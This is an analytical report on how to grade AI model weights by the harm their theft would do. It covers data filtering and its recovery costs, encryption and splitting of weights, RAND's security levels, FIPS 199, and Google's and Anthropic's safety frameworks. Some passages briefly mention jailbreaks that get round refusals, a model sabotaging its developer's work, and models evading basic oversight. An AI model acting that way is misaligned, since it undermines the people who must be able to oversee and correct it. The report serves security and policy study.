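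Another weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the test included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and retrained the model. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage has less need of the model.

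Filtering also works better in some fields than in others. It seems to work for specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking. Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Filtering might therefore lower a model's biology grade but not its cyber grade. If the cyber grade was already at least as high, the weights would need the same protection as before, because their highest grade in any field determines how well they must be protected.

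#### Attempts to make it last

Several groups tried to strengthen filtering in 2026. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the compute.

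The dilution factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned, not how much effort it would take to teach it. A thief starts with a model already trained on language and the neighbouring sciences.

Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties, then measured the cost of recovering the lost capability by training the models on the missing sequences. Full recovery cost less than $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so access to data would not be an obstacle.

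In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by regularly training the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents while it learned from everything else. They also used medicine as the stand-in. For a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as many tokens to undo this as to undo filtering alone. The last column of the table compares the number of tokens an attacker needed with the number used in the original training.

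| Experiment | Removed | Weights in the model | Tokens needed to recover | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million | 0.06 percent |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4 percent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million | 0.0005 percent |
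| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 0.01 percent |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each group defined recovery in its own way. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, and on medical exam questions their suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one after the attack. Even so, training on 2.1 million tokens would take an Nvidia A100 running at full speed only about 40 seconds by the six-operations rule of thumb.

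The most hopeful result is that the cost of recovery in the protein models grew somewhat faster than the number of weights. Extending that trend to a trillion weights gives a cost of very roughly $30,000 to $200,000, though the extrapolation covers a 300-fold increase in size and could easily be wrong. That might stop an amateur, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford it. On DOE's scale, a filtered model resembles Level C, high-grade material that needs relatively little processing.

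### Grading what a model could become

DOE's attractiveness levels classify a material by the processing it still needs before it can be used in a weapon. The gpt-oss study assessed weights in a similar way, by testing how dangerous the model could become after further training.

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time but couldn't train an equally good model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For cyber attacks, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

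The retrained model improved substantially at biology. On all but one of OpenAI's own tests, it still scored below o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold. On a set of outside tests, the two models were about equal. The retrained model's hacking barely improved, and it failed every practice network unless the testers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

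The study also suggests that diluting biology data through partial filtering may not be enough to lower a model's grade. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training to about half their size. When Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut, they found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology.

"Below High after a million dollars of further training" is probably the nearest thing AI has to an attractiveness level. It specifies the processing and the result, and a developer can apply it to closed weights as easily as to open ones. But as with DOE's rule for radioactive items, the grade depends on assumptions about the attacker. A thief with ten times the budget or better data might make the model more capable. Wallace and colleagues had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train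 on, and didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

Such a result also becomes less reliable over time. Methods of extracting plutonium from a solution change slowly, but an attacker in 2027 will have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Developers would need to keep repeating the exercise for as long as they relied on the lower grade.

### Keys, fragments and copies

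An encrypted copy of the weights is useless to a thief without the key, so security then depends on protecting the key, which may be only 32 bytes long. It would make sense to give the key the model's full grade and the encrypted file a low one, if they are kept in different places. Any site that holds both would need full protection.

Encryption works well for backups, but a model in use is harder to protect because a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed-off area of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read, ranked fourth. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Google DeepMind's *An Approach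 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also lists encrypted processing among the defences for weights, and predicts that attackers will first target the weights of the fully trained model.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways of tying weights to hardware:

- The weights are decrypted only inside a sealed-off area of an approved chip. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support this.
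- Each chip has a physical fingerprint, from tiny variations in its manufacture, and the weights only work properly on the matching chip.
- The factory builds the weights permanently into the chip's circuits.

Building the weights into a chip's circuits would make a model much more like plutonium. A thief would have to carry off an object, and the owner could count the chips to see whether one was missing. But the company couldn't update the model without making new chips, and it would still have the file the factory worked from, which a thief could copy.

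How well a lock protects a model's weights depends on what the attacker can do to the chip. *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting weights on small devices, assumes that nobody is measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out its secrets. A state that had stolen the hardware could do this in a laboratory. The design also uses one key for each model it loads. If each layer had its own key, a stolen key would expose only that layer.

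#### Pieces of a model

A large model often runs on several chips, each holding part of the weights. A thief who takes one part can't run the model, because every answer depends on calculations that use all the parts. Each part of a two-terabyte model split equally among eight chips is 250 gigabytes of numbers with no obvious use on their own.

However, the parts don't become dangerous in proportion to their size. A thief with seven of the eight might be able to train a replacement for the last at a fraction of the original cost. Someone would need to test how many parts are enough for a usable model, much as the gpt-oss study tested further training. Until then, a cautious developer would give a large fragment the same grade as the whole.

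Splitting a model also helps only if each part has to be stolen separately. Chips running one model have to exchange data very quickly, so they normally sit close together, and an intruder with an administrator's password could reach them all. In that case the parts should count as one model, as a British nuclear site counts material across all its buildings.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a more promising way to divide a model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and put knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language each in its own module of about 49 million weights. When they removed a module, the model performed much like one trained without data on that subject.

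The method was designed to give different users different abilities, but it could also help against theft. A company could keep the virology module in one highly secure facility and send the rest of the model to data centres around the world. Anyone who stole the rest would get roughly a filtered model, with the weaknesses described above. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of the missing material, and they expect an attacker with more material to recover part of the ability.

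#### More copies, more doors

A thief can combine fragments of a model, just as they can combine stocks of plutonium, but a second complete copy of the model only gives them another place to steal it from.

If each data centre holding a copy of the weights has a 1 percent chance each year of having it stolen, and thefts at different sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft across n sites is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6 percent for 10 sites and 39.5 percent for 50. To keep the total at 1 percent across 50 sites, the company would have to reduce the risk at each to about 0.02 percent.

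A rule for weights should therefore keep a model's grade the same as the number of copies grows, and either limit the number of sites or require stronger protection at each one. Nuclear rules need this less, because dividing a fixed stock of plutonium among more sites leaves less to steal at each.

### Models that anyone can download

A model's grade could also fall without any change to the model. The marginal risk of a theft is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools, including open-weight models. If a public model can do everything a stolen one could, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if both models are dangerous.

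OpenAI also used this comparison for gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing gpt-oss would add little. They probably underestimated what was already available, because they had not given the rival models the same dangerous further training as gpt-oss.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Casper and colleagues, using older research, put the lag at 6 to 12 months. If the lag is about four months, a high grade based on marginal risk won't last long.

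The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, applies this reasoning. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights the public can download. The Diffusion Rule had a similar exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one.

#### An example

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and gives it the top grade because it can break into well-defended networks. The company releases the model to customers on 1 March, without publishing the weights. On 1 July, another developer publishes an open-weight model that is just as good at breaking into networks.

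The closed model's weights were most valuable to steal before any customer had used the model. Someone who stole them on 1 January would have had six months with an ability that the public lacked. A thief who took them on 1 June would have had one month, and one who took them on 1 August would have gained nothing in that field.

On 1 July the EU exemption still wouldn't apply, because the Code requires the closed model to be inferior to the public one, and the two are equal. It might apply in September if a better public model came out. But if that model's developer had filtered virology out of its training data, and the closed model was strong in the subject, the closed model might be inferior overall and still help a thief with a virus more than the public model could. The exemption refers to capabilities in general, so a careful company would give both models the same further training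 and compare them field by field before relaxing any protections.

The company would still need its vault, because by July it would probably have a newer model that nobody had matched. Older models would move to cheaper storage as public ones overtook them, and the latest model would always get the strictest protection. If the company only started building the vault in March and needed a year to finish it, the vault would be too late for this model but in time for a successor.

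#### The objection from lost control

Diluting plutonium makes it harder to use, but a closed model keeps all its abilities when a public model catches up with it. Millions of other people's computers can then do the same things. Critics of marginal risk can fairly object that the closed model's grade has fallen because society has lost control of the ability, even though the danger has grown.

The loss is also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which it could replace on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

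Assessing marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If each new open model raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the best one before it, every release looks harmless, yet after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Under a literal reading of the EU exemption, if thieves posted a stolen model online, every weaker model would lose its protection because the public could download the stolen one.

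The objection is right about the danger to society, but that danger doesn't justify guarding a file that adds nothing to what a thief can already download. The money would do more good protecting a newer model or repairing the networks that these models can attack. An older model's weights may still reveal trade secrets or help an attacker get around the safeguards on the company's live service, but these risks rarely call for the top grade.

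A regulator could address both concerns by giving each model two ratings. The first would describe what the model can do after further training, and would never fall because of another developer's release. Hospitals, power companies and governments need this rating to know what attacks to prepare for. The second would describe how much a theft would add to what attackers can already get, and would determine how secure the weights must be.

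## What do RAND's five security levels grade?

Once a developer has rated how much harm a theft would do, it has to decide how much security that rating calls for. AI developers and policymakers usually describe security with five levels, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. Each level describes the attackers that a system should keep out, unlike nuclear categories, which describe the material.

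### Five attackers, five levels

Each of RAND's five security levels is the protection needed against the class of attacker with the same number. RAND defined the five classes by "operational capacity" (OC), which covers the people, time, money and access behind an attempted theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) repeat the definitions in RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

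| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of those attackers, at most | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login; a log of access to sensitive data |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews |
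| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, help from a state | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
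| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers; eight independent layers of security |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The attackers' budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. These budgets are rough upper limits, so a group with $100,000 to spend would fall in OC3.

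The definition of SL5 is also more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a foreign criminal gang. RAND grouped them because stopping either costs about the same, although the measures needed only partly overlap. A company at SL3 should be able to stop both.

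### How a measure gets its level

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and physical break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

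The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each vector in a single operation, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They were asked to assume the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the final scores are rough averages that leave out opinions contradicted by documented attacks.

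A security measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. For example, if OC1 and OC2 attackers score 1 on a vector, OC3 attackers score 2, OC4 attackers score 4 and OC5 attackers score 5, measures against that vector start at SL3. On eight of the 38 vectors, the three weakest classes score 1 and only OC4 or OC5 attackers score higher, so a company needs specific measures against those vectors only at SL4 or SL5.

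A cutoff just above the bottom of the scale is less cautious than it may look, because each score is for only one operation. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each of 20 independent operations had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent.

RAND used the rule as a starting point for each level's list of measures, then revised the lists with the experts. To guard against one layer of defence failing, it settled on two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting past each layer, the chance of getting past all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and about 0.4 percent with eight. This calculation only works if the layers are independent. If a single administrator's password opened several of them, the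 protection would be much weaker.

RAND calls these lists benchmarks and says they are not a complete standard. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal gang because somebody left a copy on a poorly protected server. Adopting every measure on a list is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a system has reached that level.

The feasibility scores are also estimates from 2024, and attackers have better tools now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest practice network cost $168, so an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for five runs. The attacker would still need a model that didn't refuse, and a real network might have staff watching for intruders.

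RAND's classes can accommodate this change because they depend on what an operation can do. Someone whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3, whatever their own skills. But if many amateurs move up this way, SL2 will stop a smaller share of the people who might try to steal a model.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed about details, with some wanting slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. According to RAND, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first view implies that money spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted, and the second that nobody can reach SL5.

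There is little public evidence to settle this. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company choosing SL4 or SL5 therefore relies heavily on the judgement of people who can't share their evidence.

The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers work with a model through restricted software, so that more people could use the weights without being able to copy them.

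Another heated argument was about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The idea is attractive because it could make theft much slower. A 10-gigabit-per-second network connection could carry a two-terabyte model out of a building in about 27 minutes. A service that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 0.4 megabytes a second. If hardware held all outgoing data to that rate, copying the weights would take 58 days and would use bandwidth needed for customers' answers the whole time.

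Critics told RAND that such limits wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. A larger service, or one that produces video, would need a higher limit. The measure is therefore better suited to a model that a company uses only internally than to one with millions of customers.

### The empty column

RAND's five security levels help a company estimate which attackers its security measures would stop. RAND doesn't assign models to levels and leaves others to decide which attackers a particular model should be safe from. Its conclusion states that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required".

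RAND limited its study to weights that are critical to secure, but gave no test for deciding which weights qualify. It called the assessment of large-scale risks from models "a nascent field". It suggested that developers might in future choose security measures according to a model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody had assessed yet.

In nuclear terms, the five attacker classes are like ready-made design basis threats. A security level does not depend on how dangerous the model is, so the weights of a spam filter could be at SL5 in an isolated vault, while those of the most dangerous model could be at SL1 on an ordinary office network. Matching models to levels would require a separate grade for the model, which RAND leaves to others.

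Valuable models attract stronger attackers, so a model's security level may indirectly reflect its value. But the most valuable models are not always the most dangerous if stolen. A state might make a great effort to steal a model that is excellent at designing computer chips, although the theft might kill nobody. A small model trained on virology might interest only a terrorist group with a modest budget, yet do far more harm. A company that chose its security only by who was likely to attack could protect the chip model better than the virology model.

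#### The same gap in 2026

RAND's follow-up report applies the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker. Insights are harder to protect than weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. The measures therefore rely heavily on compartmentalisation, splitting up knowledge so that few people know all of it.

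The report calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It describes the security a company would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight against a particular attacker. RAND's summary of the report says that organisations must decide for themselves which insights to protect. A company might, for example, protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights.

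The report does describe some properties that affect an insight's value to a thief, including transferability (how easily the insight works on other models and chips) and shelf life (how long it gives an advantage, which ranges from a few weeks to years). These properties resemble the attractiveness of nuclear material, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't score them or set thresholds for them. They also note that a stolen insight is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and staff to apply it, whereas stolen weights are useful immediately.

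There are good reasons to grade a model's security separately from its danger. Security specialists can judge what would stop a criminal gang, but they aren't the right people to judge whether a model could help make a virus. A scale based on attackers also stays usable when the tests for dangerous abilities change. The risk is that people take "this model is at SL3" to describe how dangerous the model is.

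### A scheme that grades the asset

Since 2004, US federal agencies have had a standard for grading information by the harm its loss would do. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199).

An agency gives each type of information three ratings: for confidentiality (the harm if outsiders see it), integrity (the harm if someone improperly changes or destroys it) and availability (the harm if people can't use it). Each can be low, moderate or high:

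- Low means a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss.
- Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss or significant injuries that don't threaten life.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss or deaths.

Attackers don't enter into these ratings. The agency considers them separately when it assesses the overall risk.

In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement agency rates sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Another example is a system that controls electricity for a large military base. Its sensor readings are not secret, but wrong or missing readings could be disastrous, so they are rated high for integrity and availability. The system's routine administrative records are rated low for all three.

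A system takes the highest rating of any information it holds, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, much as a British nuclear site does with its categories. The electricity system in the example is therefore first rated low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because they think a leak of information about the system itself would do more harm than a low rating implies.

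FIPS 199 does not cover classified information or national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets security rules for national security systems across the US government. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), known as CNSSI 1253, adopts the same ratings as FIPS 199.

For ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings becomes the overall grade, while CNSS keeps the ratings separate. The electricity system would be high overall under the ordinary method, but under CNSSI 1253 it would need high-level measures only for integrity and availability, and moderate ones for confidentiality. Separate ratings make it easier to choose the right measures. They would also suit model weights, because locking a model away reduces the risk of theft but makes the model harder to use.

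Under CNSSI 1253, agencies should also assume that insider threats exist and that sophisticated, persistent attackers are targeting their systems and may already be inside. The instruction therefore has the same two inputs as nuclear security, a grade for the asset and a description of the threat.

### Rating a set of weights

Suppose a company has spent $100 million training a closed model that completes a difficult practice attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. If the company lost access to the weights, it could restore a backup within hours, so availability might be graded moderate. If someone secretly altered the weights, the model might write faulty code for customers, but the customers' own checks should catch most of the faults, so integrity might also be graded moderate.

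Confidentiality is harder to rate. For all but the largest companies, losing control of a $100 million asset would be a major financial loss, which is enough for a high rating. But a $100 million model that designs better batteries and can't be used in an attack would get the same rating. To grade the danger to the public, the company has to ignore its own losses and estimate the harm to others.

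Two careful analysts might make that estimate as follows.

| Estimate | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a thief uses the model to attack a hospital | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Increase in the attack's chance of success, compared with the best open-weight model | 20 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 50 | 10 |
| Expected additional deaths | 1 | 0.025 |

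The two analysts differ by no more than a factor of five on any single estimate, but their results differ by a factor of 40. Analyst A would probably rate confidentiality high because the harm includes deaths. Analyst B might rate it moderate because they consider a death unlikely. FIPS 199 bases the rating on the harm that "could be expected" but doesn't specify how probable a death must be to count. A capability evaluation could narrow the second estimate but would provide little information about the other two.

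Ordinary government records are easier to rate than model weights because NIST publishes a catalogue of information types, with recommended ratings that agencies can start from and the reasons for them. The catalogue draws on a government reference model from 2007, before anyone had to rate the weights of a large language model. AI developers would need a similar catalogue of model abilities, with worked examples.

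A company that chose "high" whenever it couldn't rule out deaths would probably give most leading models that rating, which is the top one in FIPS 199. The scale can separate a public web page from a police file, but not a model that might help kill five people from one that might help kill five million. A version for model weights would need several grades above "high".

The rating would also depend on who did it. Nevo argues that AI companies would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a serious security failure, and that competition discourages each from spending much more on security than its rivals. FIPS 199 tells agencies to consider the national interest as well as their own operations. A company that considered only its own losses could overrate the battery model and underrate the one that can attack hospitals.

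### Security that takes years to build

A grade is of little use if the company can't provide the security it calls for, and SL5 takes years to prepare. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues address this problem in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from leading AI companies.

The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what companies can't add at short notice, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and a vetted workforce. It leaves many shorter-term measures to existing government standards and later versions.

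The proposed design keeps the weights in enclaves, small isolated areas within a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single facility, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights very slow even if other defences failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

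The draft requires accelerators (the chips that run AI models) to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the hardware. Current commercial chips don't meet this requirement, and new security features take years to develop, so companies have to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed.

The draft doesn't fill RAND's empty column either, because it applies to "covered models", meaning models that pass capability thresholds the company chooses itself. It mainly addresses the case of a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want.

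#### What if the grade arrives after training?

Suppose it takes three years to build the facilities and six months to switch to SL5 once they exist. A company finishes training a model, and two months of tests put the model in the top grade. If the company starts building only after the tests, it reaches SL5 three years and eight months after the end of training. If the facilities already exist, it still takes eight months.

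Even eight months may be too long. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, anyone might by then be able to download an equally capable model. To protect the model when it is most worth stealing, the company would have to start switching at least six months before training ends, and even earlier to protect the later checkpoints.

The company therefore has to make two decisions before the final test results arrive. It must decide years in advance whether to build the facilities, based on a forecast of what its future models will be able to do. It can then use a model's provisional grade to decide when to move that model in.

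Building early could waste a lot of money if dangerous models arrive later than expected. Nevo estimates that full-scale government-owned SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that preparing the facilities doesn't in itself slow AI development, since companies need not use them until they have a reason to. He also proposes starting with smaller pilot facilities, which could run finished models but not train new ones.

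Nevo suggests that these pilots could also serve as emergency facilities for models found after training to need strong protection. Moving such a model to a pilot would be better than leaving it where it was, and a pilot would cost much less than a full-scale data centre. But the move would not help if someone had already copied the weights from the less secure site where the company trained the model.

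## How do AI companies match capability to security?

RAND left others to decide which models need which level of security. AI companies do this in their frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. Google's framework is the closest to a nuclear category table because it recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own scales.

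### Google's levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. It has five "critical capability levels", Google's term for capability thresholds, and each comes with a recommended minimum level of security:

- A model that helps people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs Security Level 2+.
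- A model that gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause severe harm also needs Security Level 2+.
- So does a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this threshold exploratory.
- A model that people have used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate needs SL3.
- A model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, needs SL4.

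Google raised the first three from SL2 in this version. It created Security Level 2+ by adding measures to RAND's SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These include background checks, insider-risk specialists, and a 24-hour incident response team.

RAND's SL3 should stop insiders and criminal groups. Google doesn't claim that SL2+ would stop them, and it reserves SL3 for a threshold it considers more serious. SL2+ protection is therefore somewhere between what would stop a lone professional and what would stop a criminal syndicate, but Google hasn't defined where.

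Google also adopts RAND's goals without its benchmarks, the lists of specific measures for each level. When Google recommends SL3, it means security "generally aligned" with RAND's goal for that level, and it chooses the measures itself. This is a fair reading of the 2024 report, since RAND warned that its lists weren't a complete standard. But it makes the recommendation harder to check, because an outside auditor would have to judge whether Google's security meets the goal instead of checking it against a list.

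#### Why Google stops at SL2+ for weapons and cyber attacks

Google's reasons differ by field. It accepts that the theft of a model's weights could be highly damaging if the model helps with biological weapons, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources, and Google thinks they are unlikely to be as capable of theft as RAND's OC3 groups.

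This assumes that whoever steals the model will also use it. A criminal gang with no interest in viruses could steal the weights and sell them, or post them online, where someone with no hacking skills could download them. A shortage of capable thieves nearby is a weak reason to give plutonium a lower grade, and it is even weaker for model weights because a file crosses borders much more easily.

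For cyber attacks, Google concedes that well-resourced states might want the model. It argues that defenders could use AI too, and that society would adapt after a theft, so higher security wouldn't justify the burden on innovation. This is a better kind of argument, since it concerns the harm a theft would do. The argument depends on how quickly defenders act. A software company might fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while a hospital with old equipment might take months to install the fix. Google gives similar reasons for the manipulation threshold, saying that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself.

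Google recommends stronger security for AI research capabilities because a thief could use the stolen model to build more powerful ones. It recommends only SL3 for a model that speeds up research, since it expects much of the speedup to come from the company's tools and working methods, which a thief wouldn't get with the weights. This resembles the lower protection given to less attractive nuclear material, because both depend on what else a thief would need. Google makes no such reduction for a model that can do a whole team's work, and recommends SL4 even if that hinders innovation.

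A model reaches the SL3 threshold only after people have used it to accelerate AI progress, so its weights would already have been in daily use at a lower security level. Google partly allows for this problem by setting alert thresholds slightly before the real ones, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. The SL4 threshold instead describes an ability, which Google could test for before relying on it.

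#### A lower tier

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers models that give limited help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their significantly undermining human control.

Google doesn't recommend a RAND level for either. It judges case by case whether the security is adequate, and one test is whether it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Google can use the same test for the five critical levels, so it can accept security below the level it recommends if comparable models elsewhere are no better protected. It can also do so if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

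### Anthropic's original pairing

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale inspired by laboratory biosafety levels. The term first referred to both a class of models and the safeguards for them. In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to the safeguards and gave capability thresholds separate names.

By spring 2025 the pairing of capability with security worked much like a category table. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards. A model that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher needed ASL-3 security. Models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, needed more than ASL-3.

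Anthropic intended ASL-3 security to stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, most employees, and states that attack many targets at once with common methods, but not a state that singled out the company.

According to the record of changes in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers on 14 May 2025 by excluding all sophisticated insiders. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. About a week after the change, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

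Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought jailbreaks (ways of phrasing requests that get round a model's refusals) were more likely than theft to lead to this, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. It saw the main danger from an automated junior researcher as the possibility that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

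The first part of that explanation has a weakness. If one employee posted the weights online, many people would have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. The change may still have been sensible, because protecting against a determined insider is expensive. But Anthropic made it just before the standard applied to a real model, and lowered the standard's level of protection without renaming it.

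ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different attackers despite sharing a number. SL3 should stop an employee with sensitive access, but Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop the most capable insiders.

### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy no longer specifies an ASL for future abilities, because the company found a fixed list of controls too rigid. Anthropic still uses the term for the safeguards it already has.

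The new policy sets out, for each of four thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects these to meet the industry-wide recommendation. That recommendation includes precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights.

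Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendation for the industry differ more for new weapons that could kill at least as many people as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of its own models' uses. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, though the exact level would depend on the attackers.

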